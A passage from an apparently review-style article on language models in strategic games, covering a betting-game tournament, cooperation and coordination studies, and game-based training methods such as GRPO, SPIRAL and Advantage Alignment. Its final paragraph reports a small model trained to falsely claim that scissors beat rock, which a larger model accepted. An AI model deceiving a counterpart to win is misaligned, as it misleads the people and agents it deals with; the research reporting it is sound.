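From the 2,000 accepted games, the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible. Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. Every match was a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know which model they were facing. On each turn, a model received the rulebook, everything it had been entitled to see so far, and a list of legal actions. The models played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time, which cancels advantages like Bob's extra looks. After the researchers removed defective matches, 40,412 remained.

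The score for a match is the margin between the two players' gains, so a player who wins 3 chips from the other has a margin of 6. To rank the models, Shadarevian and colleagues fitted

y = α_i − α_j + ε,

where y is model i's margin over model j, α is a model's strength and ε is luck. The strengths add up to zero.

| Model | Strength (chips) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
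| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
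| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The fit predicts that GPT-6 Astra will beat Llama by 0.72 + 2.56 = 3.28 chips a game, and the actual margin in their matches was 3.20. The order of the top four is uncertain because their intervals overlap. The broad ranking is much firmer, since models changed places only with others of similar strength when the researchers dropped any one game and refitted the strengths.

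The weaker models mostly made basic mistakes. More than half of the bottom three's deficit against the top six came from deals in which they held weak hands, and calling a bet with a weak hand was the single error that lost them the most. All four model families tested at two levels of effort did better with extra thinking, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and it is based on three games.

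### Where the strong models pull ahead

The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest, or 1.7 times as large. Llama accounts for much of both gaps, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen 3.5 also more than doubled on the hardest games, from 1.27 chips to 2.74.

There are two reasons to discount the 1.7 ratio. First, the researchers combined the five axes into one difficulty score by giving the most weight to the axes that most separated the models, which favors a larger gap on "hard" games. The effect was small. When they learned the weights from half of the games and applied them to the other half, the gap on hard games was still 1.6 times the overall gap. Second, games with bigger pots produce bigger margins between the same two players, and this matters more. When the researchers divided the margins in each game by the typical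 spread of its payoffs under random play, the ratio was 1.35.

The top six models' lead over the bottom three depended mostly on temporal contingency. It was 1.89 chips larger in the third of games that scored highest on this measure than in the third that scored lowest, and it shrank as opponent dependence rose. The models' written reasoning showed a similar pattern. Another model graded 9,778 pieces of reasoning on how far they considered the player's own cards, future turns and the opponent. Careful reasoning about cards was associated with higher margins in games where cards mattered most, as was planning in games high in temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent had no clear link with winning, even in games where the opponent mattered most.

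Opponent models may still be important. A player who meets an unknown opponent for one deal has almost nothing to base a prediction on. The measure of opponent dependence may also be too insensitive. The researchers varied the opponent among randomly generated strategies, which probably play much alike, since none of them has a consistent habit that another player could exploit. In a related check, the particular pairing of strategies explained only 0.06% of the variation in results in the median game. A separate experiment found that opponents with a definite plan matter much more.

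### What it is worth to know the opponent's plan

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B wrote programs that specified complete strategies for both seats of 20 games. Five models then played against these programs with a full description of the opponent's strategy added to the rulebook. Three of the five models also played the same deals without the description.

With the description, the game becomes a single-agent task in which only the cards remain uncertain. The difference between the two versions therefore measures how much a correct opponent model helps. That difference was 0.72 chips per game (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30), about the same as GPT-6 Astra's lead over an average model in the tournament.

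On five of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the best and the worst possible response to each program. They scored the models between the two:

efficiency = (result − worst response) / (best response − worst response).

| Model | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | not tested |
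| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 come from lucky cards. Three frontier models, and the much smaller Gemma, exploited the program almost perfectly when given a description of it. Without the description, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 20 to 30% of the available range. As with the lamp shops, the models could solve the rest of the game and lacked only a prediction of the other player. Llama had a different problem, since its score was no better with the description.

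Even an ideal player would have a hidden score below 1, because it could not deduce a program from one deal. The experiment does not establish how far below, so the model's 0.81 is not necessarily poor play. A harder test would have the model play many deals in a row with the same program and check whether its score rose towards 1.

### Playing almost perfectly

The researchers calculated an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games, and ten models played against it. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, so the best possible result for the models was to break even. The five frontier models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88.

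For 24 of these games, the researchers also calculated the regret of every decision in the tournament, which is the number of chips the player gave up by not choosing the best action, assuming both players followed the equilibrium from then on. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions overall and in at least 98.6% on the hardest third of the games. Across the frontier models, the share fell from 98% on the easiest third to 93% on the hardest. Most of the hardest games in the full set are too large to solve, so regret could not be calculated for the games where the models' performance differs most.

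A player can have zero regret by this measure and still be easy to exploit, like someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers therefore gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium requires a random choice. None of the models randomised properly, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points. This hardly mattered in these games, where an opponent who knew Astra's habits at these points could have gained only about 0.02 chips a deal, provided that Astra played the equilibrium everywhere else.

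The game from seed 4968 shows that a model can work out the equilibrium and still misjudge how its opponent will respond. The game has three cards, and both players know who holds the queen. In equilibrium, a player with the jack often bluffs, and the player with the queen is indifferent between calling and folding. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked this out correctly. Astra then bluffed against Llama, which called every time it held the queen, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was right because almost everyone who bet held the king. Astra's strength on this easy game was −0.95, its lowest on any of the 50 games, though that figure is based on few matches.

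### From card games to a market and a negotiation

Shadarevian and colleagues ran further tournaments with ten of the models to find out how far the ranking carries over. The table compares each new ranking with the original. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| New games | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games from the same generator | 0.96 |
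| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Card game with secret objectives | 0.88 |
| Card game of drafting from a shared market | 0.66 |
| Card game of timing and bluffing | 0.84 |
| Board game with hidden areas and secret goals | 0.79 |
| Repeated competition between two sellers | 0.78 |
| Contract negotiation over four issues | 0.82 |
| The last six games combined | 0.95 |

This is the best evidence so far that strategic skill carries over to unfamiliar games. One rival explanation is that the models simply differ in general ability, which would help with anything. As a measure of that, the researchers used the text leaderboard of LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. It had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the original ranking and 0.72 with the six new games. The standard formula for holding a third quantity fixed then gives

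(0.95 − 0.75 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.72²)) ≈ 0.9,

and the paper's exact figure is 0.90. With only ten models, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00. The control is also imperfect for the question of whether solo skill carries over, because people's votes on chat answers are a poor measure of skill at mathematics or programming. A model that reasons well about everything could do better at games than at pleasing voters. Holding scores on difficult solo tasks fixed would be a better test.

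A single model's results can also differ from what a high correlation would suggest. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked fifth of the ten models on the original games, but first in the board game, third in the market, and sixth to eighth in the three card games.

The market and the negotiation are mixed-motive games, but Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the models by the difference between the two players' payoffs. A seller who earns 50 while the buyer earns 40 gets the same score as one who earns 10 while the buyer earns nothing, although the first deal is far better for the seller's principal. In the negotiation, the researchers also ranked models by their own earnings, and the correlation with the original ranking was again 0.82. The joint gain from the deals followed the original ranking less closely, at 0.54. Stronger models were clearly better at claiming a larger share, but the evidence that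 they were better at finding deals that suit both sides is weaker.

Most of the models scored about the same in the negotiation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 did well, Llama and Qwen did badly, and the other six finished within 0.12 of one another, in units of the typical spread of payoffs under random play. In the market, by comparison, scores ranged from −2.58 to 2.16. Claude Fable 5.1 and the older, open DeepSeek V3.1 had the same negotiation score. The ranking would therefore be little help to a firm choosing one of the middle six to negotiate with its suppliers, although the five weaker models made nearly all of the deals that left them worse off than no deal.

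A firm would also like to know whether a model that does well at one game will do well at a similar one. The first version of the study by Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) covered nine models and found that the performance of GPT-5 and Claude varied noticeably more between similar games than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The autumn revision, which uses a new set of axes, no longer supports that difference. In the revision, Llama's performance varies the most by far, and the leading models are too close to distinguish.

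The tournament's design leaves out much of what an economic agent faces. The same models met many times, but they had no memory of earlier deals and could not identify their opponents, so they couldn't learn about one another over time. There are never more than two players, and players in a zero-sum game gain nothing by cooperating. The six extra games relax these restrictions only slightly.

### Strangers who could help one another

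The Concordia contest, held in late 2024, tested cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results. Contestants sent in the harness for an agent, and all the agents ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. In each scenario the agents described in words what they wanted to do, and another language model, the "game master", decided what happened. There were five settings:

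- Friends choose which pub to visit, although they like different ones and some may be closed.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and the elders must also satisfy their own villagers.
- Contestants in a reality show talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

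Teams could test their agents on public scenarios during development, but the final evaluation used 14 unseen scenarios with new places, times and characters. In each scenario, the agent was either a "resident" or a "visitor". A resident played in a group made up mostly of its own copies, with a few strangers, which tested whether its way of cooperating still worked when outsiders were present. A visitor was alone among strangers and had to fit in with their habits.

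A language model scored each agent on the outcome, and the researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the worst and 1 the best result theoretically possible in that scenario. The average was 0.426. In one scenario the agents came close to 0.9, but in most they stayed below 0.5. A single agent may be unable to reach the maximum if its partners are stubborn, so the agents did not necessarily miss more than half of what they could have achieved.

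Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it required. Five of these labels each went with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from a simple baseline, called the rational agent, mainly in persuasion. However, the labels overlap heavily with the settings. Only the reality show required agents to follow conventions, and every setting except the fruit market required persuasion, so the low scores could have come from something else about those settings.

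The harnesses helped less than the teams had hoped. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which organised the event, reports in *Concordia Contest* that 15 of the 25 final entries beat the best baseline, but Smith and colleagues found that only five did so by a statistically significant margin. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents to those scenarios.

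The ranking also changed when the agents faced new partners. In a final round, the five leading agents and the rational agent played one another. Taehun Cha's agent, previously fourth, won by looking for common ground with the others while also considering its own profit. The previous leader fell to last place on the main rating, below the rational agent, although three other ranking methods placed it fourth of the six.

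Because every entry used the same small model from 2024, the contest cannot show whether stronger models cooperate better with strangers. The Cooperative AI Foundation reported that Google DeepMind released a second version of the Concordia software in 2025, and in 2026 researchers outside the contest studied the question with other games. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and models race to complete secret objectives in a game of conquest where players could make and break private deals. Models accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for people, and people were much less likely to keep the deals they made. An agent that has practised only with other models may therefore trust people too easily. New instructions based on these findings raised the agents' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%.

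### The cat, the dog and the light bulb

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that frontier models failed with unfamiliar partners even when the players had no conflict of interest. In their simplest game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, Bob must guess which, and they share all the points. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses 5 points, or signal by switching a light on or off, which loses none. Either player can also give up and receive a point or less.

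The difficulty is that "on" could mean either animal. If Alice thinks there is a probability p that Bob reads the light as she does, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points on average if Bob guesses. Removing the wall is worth a certain 10 − 5 = 5. The light is therefore the better choice only if p is above 75%, and between strangers with no agreed code it is 50%.

When different models played together, their average scores were well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary but then decided that "on" naturally meant the cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that it naturally meant the dog. Gemini coordinated well with copies of itself, so a developer who tested it only in self-play would have missed the problem. When playing as Alice, several models switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not use the light to work out the animal.

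Greater ability did not reliably help. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. In the betting games, by contrast, newer and larger models generally won. The models' choices also changed with irrelevant details, such as describing the game in German or replacing "on" and "off" with red and blue.

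Teams of different models do not always fail. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent in teams of the weaker o4-mini. The mixed teams scored higher than teams of only o4-mini and lower than teams of only Grok 3 Mini. Separately trained game-playing networks, by contrast, usually do much worse together than with their own copies. The difference may be due to the large amount that Hanabi players have written about their conventions, which both models were probably trained on, whereas no such body of writing exists for the cat and the dog.

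Hayler and colleagues addressed this problem by giving all the agents the same short statement of general principles for coordinating, which did not mention the particular game. The models then consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points. For this to work between agents from different companies, the developers would have to agree on the statement before the agents met.

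## Training experiments: what transfers between problems and games

Shadarevian and colleagues found that models good at betting games were also good at a market game, but those models differed in size, training data and almost everything else. A training experiment removes most of these differences. Researchers train a copy of one model further on a known set of tasks, then test both the original and the copy on other tasks. Outsiders rarely know everything in the original's training data, but the copy shares that data, so any difference in their results beyond chance comes from the extra training.

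A model's improvement after training may have little to do with the subject it was trained on. Almost any training can teach a small model to reason at greater length or to put its answer where the scoring software looks for it, and both raise scores on unrelated tests. The best experiments therefore train another copy of the model on something else for about as long, for comparison.

Most of the experiments train models on games and test them on mathematics, but a firm choosing a negotiating agent needs skill to carry over from problems to games. Improvement in mathematics would show that games and mathematics share some skills, but a model could have those skills and still be bad at predicting what a supplier will do.

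### From economics questions to games

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, tested whether training a model only on written economics questions makes it better at playing games. They first gave six models 2,500 questions. The table shows the percentage each answered correctly.

| Model | Mathematics | Deciding alone | Strategic settings | Deciding for a group | Logic |
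|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.6 | 75.1 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.5 | 77.5 | 51.4 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9 | 63.7 | 30.9 | 56.9 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.8 | 79.8 | 37.5 | 63.9 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 84.1 | 62.5 | 78.2 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.3 | 75.6 | 37.7 | 60.8 | 51.0 |

Gemma was the best of the four open models on single-agent questions, but it got just over a third of the strategic questions right. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the written reasoning of its much larger R1, was slightly worse than Gemma on single-agent questions and far better on strategic ones. Even so, it correctly answered only 22% of the questions on trigger strategies, such as the café owner's threat to undercut permanently after one betrayal, and GPT-4o answered 18%.

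Zhou and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 15 types of question that were hardest for the models. They used 1,800 questions for training and kept back another 300 for testing. They named the trained model Recon.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, Recon learned to reproduce example solutions, including their reasoning. The examples came from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which answered the 1,800 training questions. The researchers kept the 868 solutions that reached the right answer.

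The second stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times and software scores each answer. In Recon, a fully correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one −3, with other scores for partly correct or unreadable answers. GRPO then calculates an **advantage** for each answer, which measures how much better it was than the model's other attempts:

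A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 5, −3, −3 and −3. Their mean is −1 and their standard deviation is about 3.46. The right answer has an advantage of 6/3.46 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −2/3.46 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so GRPO needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

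GRPO also limits how far a single batch of answers can change the model. For each answer, it maximises the smaller of

w_i A_i and clip(w_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i,

where w_i is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, the model gains nothing more from a good answer once it has become 20% more likely. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a fixed reference version.

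Zhou and colleagues tested Recon on the 300 held-out questions and on two sets of ten games. In one set, it played against itself and was scored on how often the two copies reached a Nash equilibrium. In the other, GTBench, it played against a fixed opponent, in this case GPT-4o-mini, and was scored on wins.

| Test | Before training | After worked solutions | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions correct | 48.3% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
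| Equilibrium reached in self-play | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| GTBench wins | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The paper reports a final accuracy of 63%, but 186 correct answers out of 300 is 62%. The worked solutions added 34 correct answers, more than luck would plausibly produce. GRPO added only seven, which could easily be luck.

The evidence from games is weaker. Recon reached equilibrium in 19 more of the 200 self-play trials, 20 for each of ten games, which raised the rate from 0.59 to 0.69. Two games account for 14 of those 19 outcomes. Recon reached equilibrium in 13 trials of Wait-Go, up from 5, and in 19 trials of Hot-Cold, up from 13. The other eight games together gained 5 outcomes in 160 trials. On GTBench, with ten trials per game, Recon won seven more games out of 100, which could be due to chance.

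On the game closest to the lamp market, a duopoly with two competing sellers, the model's score fell from 0.15 to 0.10. That is a drop from three trials to two, so it doesn't show that training did harm. But training on 1,800 economics questions had not taught the model to find the equilibrium of a simple market.

In nim, players take turns removing objects from piles. The model won none of its ten games before training and none after. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to nim's solution being a mathematical formula that has little to do with incentives. That explanation is hard to accept, because Qwen 2.5 7B, a standard model without the reasoning training, won seven of its ten games against the same opponent. A player can also solve nim by working backwards from the end, and 250 of Recon's training questions were practice in that method.

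### Did Recon learn to look for equilibria?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that Recon acquired a "transferable equilibrium prior", a tendency to look for mutual best responses even in games it has never seen. They suggest that rewarding only correct final answers taught it to plan backwards and reject bad moves. In one sequential game, Recon drew the game tree and named the solution method, while the version trained only on worked solutions reasoned more loosely.

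The data support a narrower claim. At least 1,150 of the 1,800 training questions were about game theory, including 100 that asked for a Nash equilibrium and 500 on sustaining cooperation through punishment or long-term incentives. Recon therefore shows transfer from written questions about games to playing games, which is much more limited than transfer from economics in general. The experiment also didn't include a copy of the model trained for as long on another subject, such as chemistry, so the gains could come from more practice at careful reasoning of any kind.

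Having a model play against a copy of itself is also a weak test of whether it can predict other players, because two copies with the same habit can reach an equilibrium without either predicting the other's moves.

Principals also don't always want their agents to play the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, Recon's score rose from 0.95 to 1.00, which means that the two copies defected in every trial and earned less than they would have by cooperating. GTBench has a similar problem because it counts wins even in its negotiation game, where Recon improved from seven wins out of ten to nine, while a firm needs to know how much its agent earned.

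### From games to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on games and tests them on mathematics and other academic questions. The model plays tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker) and a simple trading game. The same model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. At the end of each game, the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Even the trading game has a winner and a loser, so the model gets no reward for finding a deal that benefits both sides.

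Because one side usually has an advantage, a raw win or loss is a misleading measure of how well the model played. Liu and colleagues correct for this with role-conditioned advantage estimation. For each game G and seat p, the software keeps a running average of past results, b, and calculates

A = R − b_{G,p}, where b_{G,p} ← α b_{G,p} + (1 − α)R after each game.

Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. Subtracting each player's average from the result gives a win an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. A draw counts as −0.4 for the first player and 0.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its academic scores fell.

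The table shows average scores on eight academic tests. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
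| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (the model Recon started from), had already had that kind of post-training and gained 2 points or less. Much of what the base models learned from games may therefore be what ordinary post-training also teaches.

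Results on the games themselves suggest the same. Liu and colleagues had their models play the three training games and three unfamiliar ones against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Qwen3-4B-Base won 19% of games on average before SPIRAL training and 60% after, but an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 58%. The instruction-tuned model also won 46% of the trading games, compared with 33% for the SPIRAL model and 39% for a version trained only on trading. On the three unfamiliar games, the SPIRAL model's win rate was 2 to 9 percentage points higher than the instruction-tuned model's.

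Results against a single opponent are a poor measure of how good these models are. In pig, a dice game none of the models had practised, the trading specialist won 98.6% of its games against Gemini but only 1.1% against the specialists in tic-tac-toe and poker.

Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, models worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions examined. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it. These habits could plausibly be what carries over, but the percentages don't show that they caused the higher scores.

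### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

A model can win at poker by learning that kings beat queens, which is no help with algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning during self-play and changed the advantage to

A_new = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

Here φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, while ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops from turn to turn. If a win has an advantage of 0.6 and the model reasoned from general principles and built on its earlier thoughts, the new advantage is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the model instead relied on knowledge specific to the card game and repeated itself, the new advantage is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so training discourages the winning play. Oddly, the formula also doesn't punish the model for losing if its reasoning is purely game-specific, because φ = 0 makes the first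 term zero.

Stratagem raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from three of 30 questions (10%) to six (20%). On AMC-23, a 40-question competition, the trained model scored 60%, compared with 50% for the base model and 45% for the researchers' rerun of SPIRAL. The SPIRAL paper had reported a rise from 42% to 62% on AMC-23 for the same base model. The rerun scored only two questions below the base model, which could be chance, but it is a poor replication of the reported gain.

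Stratagem also did better than SPIRAL against Gemini 2.0 Flash at three unfamiliar games. In Snake, for example, it won 35% of games and SPIRAL won 15%. Feng and colleagues report ten matches per game, which is too few to be confident of such differences. That description must also be incomplete, because ten matches can't produce the win rate of 0.76 that they report for SPIRAL at pig.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added 26 new zero-sum games to the three from SPIRAL. A language model wrote the new games by filling in templates whose scoring code it could not change. A second model programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game for which the two programs produced different winners. Varying the rules, board size and notation of the SPIRAL games and the new ones produced 336 versions in total.

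Training had two stages, as in Recon. The student model first imitated Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then played against its own copies. SPIRAL's running averages work badly with hundreds of versions because the model meets each one only a few times. Li and colleagues instead estimate the expected result by combining the other recent results for that version with a prediction from similar versions:

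b = (K × recent average + κ × prediction) / (K + κ),

where K is the number of other recent results. With four results and κ = 4, the two sources count equally. The more often the model has just played a version, the more weight its own results get.

The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 academic tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after it was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, then to 64.9 after self-play, in which it competed against an improving opponent. Self-play therefore added 2.4 of the 19.4 points. It added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points on the other three models, so most of the improvement came from imitation.

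Li and colleagues also trained copies on other material from the same teacher, using the same amount of text.

| Starting model | Before | Non-game problems | Three SPIRAL games | GameSmith games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

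This comparison, which Recon lacks, suggests that games are much less special as training material. Training on ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics produced most of the gain that games did on three models, and a larger gain than games on Mistral. More variety among the games did help, since with the amount of text fixed, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23. When the researchers removed the teacher's reasoning and left only its moves, the score fell to 28.8, far below the model's score before training.

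### Whether the gains need an opponent

In SPIRAL, models learned more from self-play than from training against a fixed opponent. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its academic scores stopped improving once it had found moves that worked against Gemini. When a model trained by self-play, its win rate against a recent version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%.

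One interpretation is that the model benefits from having to anticipate a clever rival. Another is that an equally strong opponent keeps the exercises at the right difficulty, which a well-chosen set of puzzles could also do. *Play to Generalize* (2025) helps to distinguish these. In it, Xie, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on two simple visual games. In Rotation, which has no opponent, the model sees two pictures of an object and has to tell whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

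The other game is Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake towards apples. In training, the model sees a single position from a recorded game, names the best and worst next moves, and earns a reward if they match the labels. The best move is the one that takes the snake towards the nearest apple without getting it killed. The board also contains a second snake, but it is an obstacle that never reacts to the model's choice, so both games are effectively single-agent tasks.

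| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Questions about pictures of blocks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 | 49.1 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 | 62.3 |
| Rotation | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Both | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 | 63.1 |

Training on Rotation helped as much as training on Snake, so a model can gain from a game with no opponent. The gain in mathematics was under 3 points, and most of the rise in the average came from the questions about blocks. Several models that other teams had trained on mathematics and reasoning problems did about as well on those questions.

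The training depended on correct feedback. When Xie and colleagues rewarded the model for matching random moves, its scores barely changed. Limiting Snake to positions of moderate difficulty raised the average from 60.6 to 62.3, which fits the idea that suitable difficulty matters more than an opponent. The experiment shows that some gains don't require an opponent, but it doesn't show that self-play adds nothing, because it differs from SPIRAL in its model, tests and use of images.

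The trained model also did better at Atari games it had never practised. Its total score over seven games rose from 1,253 to 2,251, and Ms. Pac-Man accounted for 700 of those points. In Pong, which is played against a computer-controlled opponent, it scored −26 both before and after training.

### Training in social dilemmas

None of this training rewarded a model for reaching an agreement that suits both sides. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models in three games where such agreements are possible but each player is tempted to take more. The games include the repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels and a game in which players divide hats, books and balls.

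The third game, Trust-and-Split, is closest to a negotiation. Two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Every round, each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If their claims add up to more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to their claims.

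If the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, that player earns 100 points and the other earns nothing. Each player gets the winning hand half the time, so both average 50. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5. A player with the losing hand is still tempted to claim all ten coins instead of none, because this earns them 5 points, even though it reduces the other player's score by 50.

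With ordinary GRPO, in which each copy maximises its own score, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then claimed every coin. Each copy learned as if the other's behaviour were fixed. Greed maximises a copy's score under that assumption, which ignores that its claims also teach the other copy to be greedy.

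An obvious remedy is to reward each player for the sum of both scores. This produced nearly perfect cooperation, but also agents that a greedy partner could easily exploit. Piche and colleagues had more success with Advantage Alignment, an existing method that they adapted to language models. It replaces the agent's advantage in round t with

A_t + βγ B_t × (γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …),

where A is the agent's own advantage, B is the other player's, γ is a discount that gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose that βγ is 0.5 and that a generous claim has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent has been doing well, so that the bracket equals 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, and training encourages the generosity. If the agent has been doing badly and the bracket is −2, the total is −4, and training discourages it. The agent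 learns to be generous to partners who have treated it well.

The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Training objective | With a partner trained the same way | With a greedy partner | Greedy partner's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both scores | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation for near-complete protection from exploitation. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earned 37.1.

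Piche and colleagues also tested what happens when one side can practise against the other, by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. The same kind of model learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, because no other strategy gave it a higher reward. A company whose agent negotiates with thousands of suppliers is open to the same kind of exploitation as GPT-OSS if any of those suppliers can run enough practice negotiations against the agent.

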